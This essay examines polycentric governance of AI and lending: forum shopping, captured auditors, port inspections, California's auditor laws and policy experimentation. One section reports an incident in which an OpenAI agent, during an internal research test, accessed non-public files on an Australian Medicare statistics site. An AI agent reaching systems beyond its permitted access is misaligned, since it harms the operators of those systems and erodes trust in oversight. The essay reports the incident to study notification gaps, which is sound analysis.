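A lender that wants less oversight can, if more than one authority could supervise it, pick the one whose rules or judgement suit it best. This is called forum shopping, and it can weaken human oversight even if no regulator changes its standards.

Suppose three regulators supervise 100 lenders each. Every year, the strictest inspects 30% of its lenders to check that people really review loans, the middle one inspects 20%, and the most lenient inspects 10%, so 20% of all lenders are inspected. Then 60 lenders move from the strictest regulator to the most lenient, and 30 move there from the middle one. The share inspected falls to 15%, although no regulator has changed its rules. If the most lenient regulator gets no extra inspectors, it can still inspect only ten lenders, now out of 190, and the overall share falls to 12%.

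This is not a race to the bottom, because no regulator has reacted to another. If the regulators kept their inspection rates unchanged, Konisky's method would not detect the lenders' move, so a researcher would also have to record where the lenders went. But forum shopping can start a race, because a regulator funded by lenders' fees has a strong reason to become more lenient after losing 60 of its 100 lenders.

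*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) lists four forms of forum shopping among international organisations: moving to another venue, abandoning an organisation, creating a new one, and working in several at once so that they compete. A lender could use any of these within one country, by applying for a different kind of licence, quitting an industry code that requires human review, setting up a certification body with its competitors, or telling each of two regulators that the other had offered easier terms.

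Powerful parties are usually better at forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful moves between international forums. When a UN trade body took up intellectual property, rich countries pushed the subject to a specialised agency and later to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Governments also sometimes send an issue to a forum with little power to placate voters at home.

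Weaker parties can use the same tactic to find a forum willing to act. Campaigners against landmines gave up on UN weapons talks in which any state could block a decision, and helped bring about a separate treaty banning the mines in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons later threatened to leave the same UN talks. A rejected borrower can likewise take a complaint to a data protection authority if the financial regulator ignores it.

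Having several authorities can strengthen or weaken oversight, depending largely on how many of them must agree. Suppose there are $n$ authorities, and each is lax with probability $p$, independently of the others. A firm that needs approval from only one can find a lax one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If every authority can stop the firm, it escapes strict oversight only when all of them are lax, which has probability $p^n$. With five authorities and $p=0.2$, the firm has a 67% chance of escaping if it needs one approval and a 0.03% chance if it needs all five. Real authorities are rarely this independent, but adding another still makes evasion easier when one approval is enough and harder when all must approve.

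### Lenders that chose their supervisor

Before 2008, an American lender needed only one approval to operate. It could be a national bank, a state bank or a savings institution, known as a thrift, and each type had a different main supervisor. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts and funded itself with the fees they paid.

Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, converted its bank to a thrift in March 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found an internal company document describing the OTS as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve. Washington Mutual had already been a thrift for years, and it supplied up to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to a Senate investigation. OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, but the agency was slow to force the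 bank to correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history.

The evidence that forum shopping led to disaster here is weaker than the sequence of events suggests. Countrywide had made many of its worst loans before it switched to the OTS. Thrifts had to concentrate on mortgages, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any supervisor, and several large banks outside the OTS also needed rescuing. Countrywide's move shows that a lender will choose a supervisor for its leniency, but it doesn't show how much damage that choice did.

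State banks provide better evidence that the supervisor matters, because federal and state examiners inspect them in turn on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The banks could not choose who came next, so the difference cannot be due to weak banks picking lenient examiners. A bank that could choose its examiner would gain a good deal by choosing the state.

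Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 and divided its work among the remaining federal regulators. It also limited troubled banks' ability to change supervisors while under a formal enforcement order. That restriction may be the more useful precedent for AI, because it leaves a healthy firm free to look for a competent regulator but stops a firm from leaving just as its regulator starts to act. A financial authority could apply the same rule to a lender under investigation for sham human review.

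### Ships, flags and ports

A legislature cannot abolish a lax authority in another country. Ports faced this problem with unsafe ships. A ship must register in a country and fly its flag, and that country is responsible for the ship's safety. The owner can register it in almost any country. Some countries that accept foreign owners have good safety records, but others have collected fees and inspected very little.

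Ports could decide whether a ship was fit to leave, whatever flag it flew. In 1982, four years after the tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and caused a huge oil spill, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Under it, they inspect foreign ships to common standards and detain dangerous ones. They apply the main safety conventions even to ships whose flag states have not ratified them, so registering a ship in a lax state does not exempt it.

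The ports share their results in a common database, so one country can rely on another's recent inspection. They publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors detain ships flying each flag. Since 2011 they have inspected ships with poor records more often, and they can ban a ship from the whole region after repeated detentions. Similar agreements now cover most of the world's seas. Any port on a ship's route can stop it, even though its owner still needs only one flag.

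Port inspections worked reasonably well. Inspectors in the Paris Memorandum region detained nearly 10% of the ships they inspected in 2000 and about 3% by the mid-2010s, though the rate has since risen to around 4%. Inspections don't explain the whole decline, because owners also scrapped old ships and international safety rules became stricter. Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 are more direct evidence. Pierre Cariou and his colleagues found that the number of defects on a ship fell by more than half by its next inspection, although some ships in unusually bad condition would have improved anyway.

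Inspectors are best at finding problems they can see in a short visit, such as a corroded hull or a broken lifeboat. They have more trouble finding out how long the crew works at sea. Owners can also avoid strict ports. Many old tankers that carry sanctioned oil change flags frequently and trade mainly with countries that are unlikely to detain them.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a port is the country where a lender's customers live, because its rules apply wherever the model runs. But the lender's human review, like a crew's working hours and unlike a ship's hull, is hard to check in a one-day visit. An inspector will see reviewers at their desks, but needs months of records to learn how long they usually spend on a file.

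The shared database is probably the easiest part to copy. United Nations University proposes a "governance passport", an auditable record of how a developer trains, tests, evaluates and monitors its models, and wants market access to depend on it. A small country could then use evidence that it could not afford to collect itself. Countries would also recognise one another's certificates under the proposal, which would spare smaller companies some of the cost of complying with dozens of regimes. However, if every country accepts certificates from every other, a developer could enter all of their markets through one lax certifier. Ports avoid this problem by keeping the right to inspect ships themselves.

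### Who picks the verifier

A firm can also forum-shop among private auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client to one who did not.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group carried on as before, while in the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A technical team revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

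Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by honest error. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions by the worst polluters. Honest audits had this effect presumably because the regulator was known to punish extreme violations.

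Let $V$ be the future fees an auditor expects from a client, $q$ the chance of losing the client after a truthful bad report, $b$ the chance that a repeat measurement exposes a false one, and $F$ the penalty for being caught. A false report pays when

$$qV > bF.$$

If the future fees are worth 500,000, the chance $q$ of losing the client is 40% and repeat checks expose one false report in five, the penalty must be at least 1 million to keep the auditor honest. Random assignment reduces $q$ to roughly zero because the client can neither rehire nor dismiss the auditor, so even a modest penalty is enough. But the experiment introduced these changes together, so we can't tell from it how well random assignment would work without central payment or repeat checks.

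California adopted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

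The company under assessment still picks the verifier and can pay it. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a verifier to accept market-rate fees from that company, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It also requires the state to consider whether a verifier can reach its conclusions independently of the company. These provisions prevent a company from paying only for a good report. But they do little about the prospect of future fees, which corrupted the audits in Gujarat, because a company that dislikes an honest report can pay in full and hire another verifier the next year.

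AB 1405 adds some protection by barring auditors from taking on a company if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors also may not evaluate their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The state can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the registry. But legislators weakened one safeguard. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

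Neither law requires a company to have an audit, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework. This makes random assignment harder to add, because a careless company that was assigned a strict verifier could cancel the audit, which the Gujarat factories could not do. The main incentive to volunteer is that courts may consider an audit if the company is sued for harm. They need not treat the audit as conclusive, so a judge could give less weight to one from a verifier that gets most of its income from the company.

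BSA, a software industry group, objected before passage that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. It also wanted legislators to establish where verification was needed before regulating verifiers. The objection about qualifications is a good one, because a company can shop among verifiers more easily if some of them know too little to find problems. The state can still fix this in the criteria that an executive order requires it to publish by May 2027.

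In November an expert panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended that the state go further by setting baseline standards and requiring independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also suggested the state consider assigning verifiers itself. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. METR is a nonprofit, so the pressure does not depend on a profit motive.

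Randomly assigning verifiers would be harder for AI than for factories. A technician can repeat a measurement of smoke, but two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Few organisations can assess the most advanced models, so a verifier would soon be assigned to the same company again. The state could also misuse its power to assign verifiers by favouring organisations that share the governor's politics. Audits of human oversight in lending or hiring would be an easier place to start, because a second auditor can count reviewed files and plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. But the panel dealt only with catastrophic risks, not automated discrimination.

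### Rules that contradict each other

Regulators can also fail when no firm is playing them off against one another. For example, two authorities may give conflicting instructions, each for good reasons.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which leave the ozone layer intact but are potent greenhouse gases. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to limit their emissions of greenhouse gases, including HFCs, while the Montreal Protocol continued to encourage the use of HFCs. Cihon and colleagues use this as a leading example of conflict between environmental agreements.

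Despite this conflict, the ozone treaty slowed global warming on balance, at least at first, because many of the chemicals that HFCs replaced were even stronger greenhouse gases. The danger was that HFC use would keep growing as more people bought air conditioners. In 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits them to phasing HFCs down over several decades.

The existing treaty resolved the conflict without a world environment agency, but only 29 years after the original agreement. The delay came mostly from negotiating who would cut first and waiting for affordable substitutes, not from discovering that HFCs warm the climate. A body that only identified contradictions would therefore have saved little time.

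AI rules can conflict in the same way. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, while data protection law restricts the use of the ethnicity or health data they may need to do so. Legislators anticipated this problem and wrote an exception into the Act, which was comparatively easy because the same institutions had made both laws. If a bank regulator in one country requires lenders to keep records of every automated decision and a privacy regulator in another requires them to delete the same records, there may be no institution with the authority to write an exception.

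### A warning that took three months

A harm can also go unanswered because of a coordination gap, where no authority is responsible for it or the responsible one does not hear of it in time. Australia had such a gap in 2026, when an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a government site that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

The agent was researching medical spending in an internal OpenAI test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The case is useful mainly because it shows how slowly news of an AI incident can travel. Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that the government later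 gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, but nobody there reads the message that day |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team |
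| 14 September | Other technology executives at the agency |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The public |

The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident 92 days after it happened. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not notice what its agent had done. The company then took at least 29 days to tell Australia, and the news took another nine days to get from Services Australia to the Prime Minister's office.

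OpenAI sent the warning to an address for public tip-offs, which the agency's staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. The company attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A few days of checking would have been reasonable, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and the details later. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its system five days after receiving the email, much less time than OpenAI took to report it.

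Services Australia was responsible for the security of its site and OpenAI for its agent, but neither responsibility guaranteed a prompt warning. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report the breach, but Services Australia could not report what it did not know about. OpenAI knew, but its agent had taken no personal information of the kind that would normally trigger such a law.

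Competition can widen this gap. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. As a result, it faced a government taskforce, an investigation into possible crimes and several weeks of bad press. A rival that never searched its own records would have nothing to disclose and might look safer to customers. As long as searching is voluntary, competitors can learn from the more thorough company's mistakes without doing their own search or facing the same consequences.

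### Closing gaps without a central body

One response to these failures is to keep the many authorities and connect them better. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sort AI policies into layers, from broad principles to detailed technical instruments. The number of layers grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025. A second tool maps the policies by subject, and a third traces how one builds on another. The paper argues that the system can remain coherent if its parts connect well, even if they never converge on the same rules.

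Officials and experts who discussed the tools in April broadly agreed that a large number of policies is not in itself the problem. One speaker said some apparent conflicts arise only because countries are moving in the same direction at different speeds. A map can also save work by showing a company that a procedure it follows for one standard largely satisfies another. This matters most for small organisations and public bodies, which some participants said spend the most effort, relative to their size, on reconciling overlapping duties. Others warned that forcing the rules to match could reduce them all to the lowest common standard.

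Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2020 that researchers monitor whether international bodies contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. Surveys of officials and automated comparison of documents could give early warning of a conflict like the one over HFCs. Monitoring can show where two rules clash, but it cannot make either authority give way. It would still not meet Vincent Ostrom's third condition for polycentric systems, which is some arrangement for resolving conflicts. Whether that arrangement has to be a central authority is a separate question.

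Notification duties are more promising for cases like the Medicare incident, because they require developers to report by a deadline. California already gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and Newsom's panel wants to cut this to 48 hours. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare incident from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did. A 48-hour limit would have required a report by 14 August, 27 days before the actual report.

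But that report would have gone to California, and Services Australia would have learned nothing unless someone in Sacramento passed it on. The duty would therefore have to include telling whoever runs the affected system. It would also have to cover more kinds of incidents, because the current California law is aimed at catastrophic harm and probably doesn't cover an agent that reads some statistics without permission. Participants in the April discussion asked for shared definitions that separate near misses from actual failures. Without them, one country could receive thousands of trivial reports while another missed a serious one because the developer had classified it differently.

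Even a perfect 48-hour rule would not have shortened the first 56 of the 92 days, because the clock starts only when the company discovers the incident. The rule could also lengthen that period, because a company can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. A better rule would require developers to search their agents' activity records regularly, and would let an outside evaluator repeat the search on a random sample, much as the technical team did in Gujarat.

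None of this requires a world regulator. Australia could require it of every developer that sells AI services to Australians, and its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The requirement would apply to OpenAI, which has Australian customers, but it would do less about a developer with none, whose agent could reach an Australian site just as easily. Australia would then depend on that developer's own government to impose the duty and pass on the warning.

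## What many parallel experiments can teach, and how fast

Suppose Australia gave AI developers 48 hours to report an incident while California kept its limit of 15 days. Other governments could compare the warnings each received and copy the better rule. Many centres might govern AI better than one because they can try several rules at once. Justice Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a courageous state could "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country, a year before he warned of a race of laxity.

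The argument for learning from parallel experiments has four steps. Governments or firms try different rules, somebody measures the results, good rules spread, and bad ones can be reversed. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only 41% of the time.

Rules can also spread without anyone measuring their results. California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 let manufacturers set minimum retail prices. Strumpf (2002) recounts in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* that ten other states copied it word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Congress did not withdraw federal protection for such laws until 1975.

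### Small police departments and large ones

The best-known evidence for polycentric governance comes from American policing. Around 1970, reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues went to Indianapolis and compared neighbourhoods under the city's police with very similar neighbouring suburbs that had their own small departments. This similarity made differences in income or housing less likely to explain the results. The researchers asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, how fast the police came and how they rated the service.

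The suburbs with small departments generally did better. The team extended the work to the Chicago and St. Louis areas, repeated it in Grand Rapids and Nashville, and checked the results against a survey of residents in 109 cities. Chicago spent an estimated 14 times as much per resident as two poor suburbs with tiny police forces, but people in the suburbs rated their police about as highly or higher. Across these comparisons, the team found no large department that outperformed the small ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Size did help with some tasks. Metropolitan areas were most efficient when many departments patrolled the streets but only a few ran radio communications and crime laboratories.

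People choose where to live, so some of the difference may come from the residents rather than the police. A more important limitation for AI is that the studies compared departments of different sizes but did not track whether good practices spread. A small department may do well because its officers know the streets, even if it learns nothing from neighbouring departments. The police studies are therefore good evidence that many centres can provide a local service well, but they only weakly support the claim that those centres learn from one another.

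The incentives also differ from those in lending. A town that pays for careful policing keeps most of the benefit, and its residents notice. Some taxpayers might leave for a cheaper town, but they would give up the better policing. Farmers who maintain an irrigation canal get the water themselves, which may help explain why Ostrom later found that farmers in Nepal often ran canals better than the government did. A lender that keeps its reviewers, by contrast, pays for a benefit that goes largely to rejected applicants, and it may lose customers to cheaper rivals.

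China's Pearl River basin is a closer comparison. Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, cites research on its many governing authorities, which had little incentive to cooperate and competed intensely for resources. The competition made the system less effective and less able to adapt. This is only one case, but it suggests that success in policing may not carry over where each centre gains at its neighbours' expense.

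### Seven conditions for learning

Carlisle also drew up seven conditions that should help a polycentric system deliver the benefits its supporters expect, and later published them with his supervisor, Rebecca Gruby:

- The centres use different rules.
- Some general rules and norms limit what everyone may do and encourage people to try new solutions.
- The centres have ways to deliberate and learn together.
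- People can hold the decision-makers to account.
- Disputes can go to a variety of formal and informal bodies.
- Centres exist at several levels and across political borders.
- Their authority covers the whole area of the problem.

Carlisle does not claim that all seven conditions are necessary everywhere. He applied them to a coastal fishery in the Pacific country of Palau and found shortcomings that partly explained why it delivered fewer benefits than expected. Because he examined only one fishery, using his own checklist, the result shows that the conditions are useful for diagnosing problems but not that they predict success.

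Carlisle points out that nothing in polycentric governance stops centres from all choosing the same policy, which would leave them with nothing to compare. AI companies have a good reason to encourage this, since one set of rules costs less to follow than fifty. Powerful participants can also dominate the forums where centres learn from each other and skew the information in their favour. AI developers may not need to dominate a forum to skew information about AI incidents, because most of the records belong to them.

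Authority must cover the whole problem, which is harder to achieve for some uses of AI than for others. Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues noted in 1961 that Pasadena could not control its smog because the causes lay mostly outside the city. A country that regulates everyone who lends to its residents can control how AI is used in that lending. But when an American company's agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics, the source of the problem was outside Australia, as Pasadena's smog was mostly from outside the city.

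### Mixed results and short studies

*Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 179 empirical articles to see whether polycentric governance usually works when these conditions are met. Many of the articles used the idea only as a frame or a recommendation, so the review took its findings from the 112 that studied it more directly.

Many case studies found that polycentric arrangements improved the use of natural resources or helped people adapt to change, while others found them ineffective or harmful. Nearly a dozen reported that the arrangements created opportunities for experimentation and learning. At least five reported that this does not happen automatically, and some found that it depends on links between the people involved. At least a dozen associated polycentric governance with higher coordination costs, at least eight with weak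 accountability, and at least four with manipulation by powerful parties.

These counts don't measure how often polycentric governance succeeds, because researchers choose cases that interest them. Only 33 studies stated an explicit hypothesis, and many were so unclear about what they were comparing that Baldwin and colleagues gave up on comparing cases systematically. One of the reviewers was Michael McGinnis, who had directed the research centre that the Ostroms founded, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

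Most of the studies also covered two years or less, which is long enough to see a new rule in use but often too short to see whether it spreads or is corrected. No study directly tested the claim that successful adjustments accumulate over time. One of the few longer studies compared the lobster fisheries of Maine and Nova Scotia. Maine let its fishers change the rules based on experience, while Nova Scotia gave its fishers less opportunity to do so, and its governance system declined.

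American health care shows that a system can experiment constantly and still perform badly. Federal and state governments, employers, insurers, hospitals and professional bodies all make decisions about it, and this arrangement has survived many attempts at reform. The United States spends more per person on health than any other country, but Americans die about four years earlier than people in comparable rich countries. Drugs, guns and car crashes account for part of that gap, so medical care is not responsible for all of it.

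In his 2011 paper on the costs of polycentric governance, McGinnis describes American health care as a complex polycentric system that too often lacks effective ways for a community to act together. His general model helps explain how such a system can last. Creating an organisation takes more resources than maintaining one, so existing bodies tend to survive. Groups that can organise easily do so first and may shift burdens onto groups that cannot. The system can then be stable because the people who would gain from changing it are too scattered to act, as wrongly refused borrowers are.

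McGinnis gives a more hopeful account in *Commons, Institutional Diversity, and Polycentric Governance in US Health Policy*. He traces the system's parts to the creativity of researchers, doctors, insurers, officials and patients, who keep devising treatments, ways to reduce medical errors and new methods of payment. The two accounts are compatible. American health care has many experiments, but a hospital that finds a cheaper way to treat patients may lose income by using it, and no one else has to copy it.

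### Why governments wait for one another

A government that tries a new rule pays for the trial, but every other government can learn from it for free. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first.

Suppose a trial costs a state $k$ and has a probability $p$ of producing a rule worth 1 to any state that adopts it. If $m$ other states are already running independent trials, one more is useful only when all of theirs fail and the new one succeeds. A state looking after its own interests will run it only if

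$$p(1-p)^m > k.$$

For $n$ states together, the extra trial is worth running if

$$n\,p(1-p)^m > k.$$

With 50 states, $p=0.5$ and a trial cost of $k=0.1$ (numbers invented for illustration), three states will each run a trial, although eight trials would be best for the country. If competition also causes the first states to act to lose business worth 0.2 to their neighbours, the cost to each rises to 0.3 and only one state runs a trial. Eight trials would still be best for the country, because the lost business moves to other states.

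Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013) credits Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) with pioneering the formal analysis of this problem and showing that it discourages politicians who want to keep their jobs from trying new policies. Researchers later modeled when a central government would experiment more.

Strumpf compares two regions that choose policies separately with a central government that must choose one policy for both. The choice is between a familiar policy and an untested one, and the results in one region carry information about the other. Unless the new policy looks extremely good or bad from the start, the central government experiments more than separate regions do when the policy is likely to work equally well in both places. The similarity makes a central trial more useful, and it makes each separate region keener to wait for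 the other to experiment. A larger number of regions also favours central experimentation. If there are several new policies to try, however, separate regions may experiment more, because each learns more by testing something its neighbour has not.

These results are ambiguous for AI. A frontier model is the same product in New York and Illinois, which favours a central trial, but many separate trials could be better because nobody knows whether disclosure, audits or licences work best. Strumpf also assumes that a central government must apply one policy everywhere, which doesn't hold for some countries, such as China, which runs local experiments.

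Callander and Harstad add that states may run the wrong kind of trial. In their model, each state chooses both whether to experiment and what to experiment with. A state that tests a policy its neighbour would like gives the neighbour a reason to wait. Each state therefore picks a policy that is less useful to its neighbour, even if that policy also suits the state itself less well. A state could do this with AI by designing an audit around an agency that no other state has.

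A central government can reduce the problem by promising to adopt one of the successful policies for everyone later. States then compete to have theirs chosen, which gives them a reason to experiment and to make their policies acceptable to others. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament. Its drawback is that some states end up with a policy that suits them less. It also works only if states expect the central government to choose among their policies. A state that expects Washington to simply strike down its AI law has less reason to experiment.

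### Three laws for the same few companies

California, New York and Illinois have gone first anyway, each passing a law on frontier AI developers. The laws differ enough to allow some comparison.

| State | Start | Distinctive requirement | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Published safety plans, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | Whether companies follow their own plans |
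| New York | January 2027 | Reports of incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office to oversee developers | Whether a shorter deadline brings earlier warnings or just less accurate ones |
| Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Audits of developers | Whether auditors find problems that companies had not disclosed |

New York brought its RAISE Act closer to California's law before finalizing it, and Governor Kathy Hochul presented the result as building on California's framework. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date. Companies will find it easier to follow both laws because they are similar, but other states will learn less from comparing them.

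A bigger difficulty is that all three laws cover largely the same companies. The police researchers could compare neighbourhoods because different departments served them. OpenAI uses the same safeguards for Californians and New Yorkers, so if its safety improves in 2027, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome which state's law caused it. A strict law in one state may also improve what the company does everywhere, which helps the public but makes the other states' laws look better than they are.

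The comparison works better for the information each state receives. Officials could check how many incident reports reach New York first, and how often reports made within 72 hours turn out to be wrong. Once audits begin in Illinois, officials could directly test whether disclosure is enough by comparing the auditors' findings with what the same companies told California.

The number of incidents is a much poorer measure, because a state whose law encourages companies to search their records for incidents could appear to be the least safe. California's yearly summaries of incident reports, due from 2027, will be anonymous and combined, so outsiders will find it hard to correct for this. States could share the underlying reports with one another in confidence, much as European ports share their inspection results.

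Other legislatures, Congress and foreign governments could use these lessons. A bank regulator would learn less, because the laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks and don't test how well a loan officer checks a file. It could still borrow the states' methods, for instance by auditing a sample of lenders to see whether they reported their errors honestly.

### Eighteen months before the first audit

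Illinois signed its law in July 2026, about 18 months before the audits can begin. AI will have changed a good deal by then. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimates that it doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, 18 months contain 4.5 doublings, and

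$$2^{4.5} \approx 23.$$

If the models available when the law is signed can do a task that takes one working day, those available when the auditors arrive would be able to do one that takes more than four weeks.

This estimate is very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Over 18 months, horizons would grow about 70-fold at the faster rate and 7-fold at the slower one. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest model it had tested by then had already reached or passed that limit.

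Other states will have to wait even longer to learn from Illinois. If the first audits take six months and another legislature then needs a year to pass its own version, the first copy that uses Illinois's results will come three years after the original law. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would grow about 500-fold in that period. A number this large is more a reason to distrust the extrapolation than to plan around it, but even the slowest of these rates gives nearly 50-fold growth.

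Rules do not go out of date as fast as models improve, however, and lessons about people's incentives last longer than lessons about a particular technology. California's law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, a threshold that can miss dangerous systems once developers need less computing to build them. But auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when the factory did not choose and pay them, and that finding should still hold for an AI model with a horizon of a month.

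Governments can also run much faster trials where errors are common. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether loan officers catch more mistakes by reviewing a few files slowly or every file quickly. It could randomly assign officers to the two methods and plant errors in the files. One group might catch 17% of the errors and the other 5%, roughly the early and late refusal rates in Anthropic's test of its coding agent. With a difference that large, about 100 planted errors per group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting it. A large lender could finish such a trial in weeks.

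States cannot learn how to prevent rare disasters by comparing outcomes. To be 95% confident that a safeguard keeps the risk of catastrophe below one in a thousand per developer per year, a government would need to see one developer operate for about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, or ten developers for 300 years. Passing more state laws would not produce that evidence in time to be useful. For these risks, states can only compare indirect signs, such as near misses or how models behave in tests.

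### Going back after a failed trial

Brandeis's claim that a state's experiment poses no risk to the rest of the country assumes that the state can contain the harm. The experiment is also much more useful if the state can return to its old rule. Whether it can return depends on what firms did with the freedom the new rule gave them.

Settings are the easiest to reverse. A company that let a coding agent act without approval can require approval again the same day. A lender can reopen an automated refusal if it kept the applicant's file and the reasons for the decision, but this won't help a shopkeeper who has already lost her lease.

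Human reviewers are hard to bring back once they have gone. A lender that dismissed 400 loan officers must find and train new ones, and if every lender dismissed its officers at about the same time, few experienced people will still be looking for that work. Each lender may also put off rehiring until a rule makes its rivals rehire too.

Unread code is a different problem. At the software company He and colleagues studied, managers could slow the work down tomorrow so that people reviewed every new change, but the program would still contain the changes nobody had read. Developers build on earlier code, so the longer the company waits, the more work it takes to find and remove a flaw. The same problem would be more serious for an AI company that let AI systems design and train their successors with little supervision. The company could put its researchers back in charge, but they might not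 be able to tell which flaws the new model had inherited.

Some steps are irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. A government can ban autonomous weapons after one kills the wrong person, but the ban cannot undo that death. A single state should not treat decisions like these as local experiments, because people elsewhere bear much of the risk and had no say.

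A government can test delegation while keeping the ability to reverse it. It could let a randomly chosen tenth of lenders drop human review for a year, require them to keep full records, and have people re-examine a sample of their decisions. The other lenders would still have their reviewers if the trial failed. But the chosen lenders would have lower costs, and their competitors would soon demand the same freedom. The regulator could limit how many more loans the chosen lenders may make during the trial, so that they can't take their rivals' customers before the results are known.

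## Overlapping checks and the failures that hit them together

A regulator that lets some lenders drop human review for a year relies on other institutions to catch the errors reviewers would have caught. An auditor may notice a pattern of wrongly refused loans, the credit bureau may question the data, or a court may hear a complaint. Each will miss some problems, but they seem unlikely to all miss the same one.

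The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for this kind of overlap in 1969. He recalled a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable and adaptable because it is so redundant. Writers on polycentric governance make the same claim about institutions. *The Fundamentals*, from the American environmental research centre SESYNC, counts functional redundancy among the features that reduce the risk of governance failure.

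### What a shared failure does to the odds

When a firm needs approval from every authority, any one of them can stop a harm. If there are $n$ such overseers and each fails independently with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $p^n$. Five overseers that each fail 20% of the time would all fail together only about 0.03% of the time, so fairly unreliable bodies can make a very reliable system.

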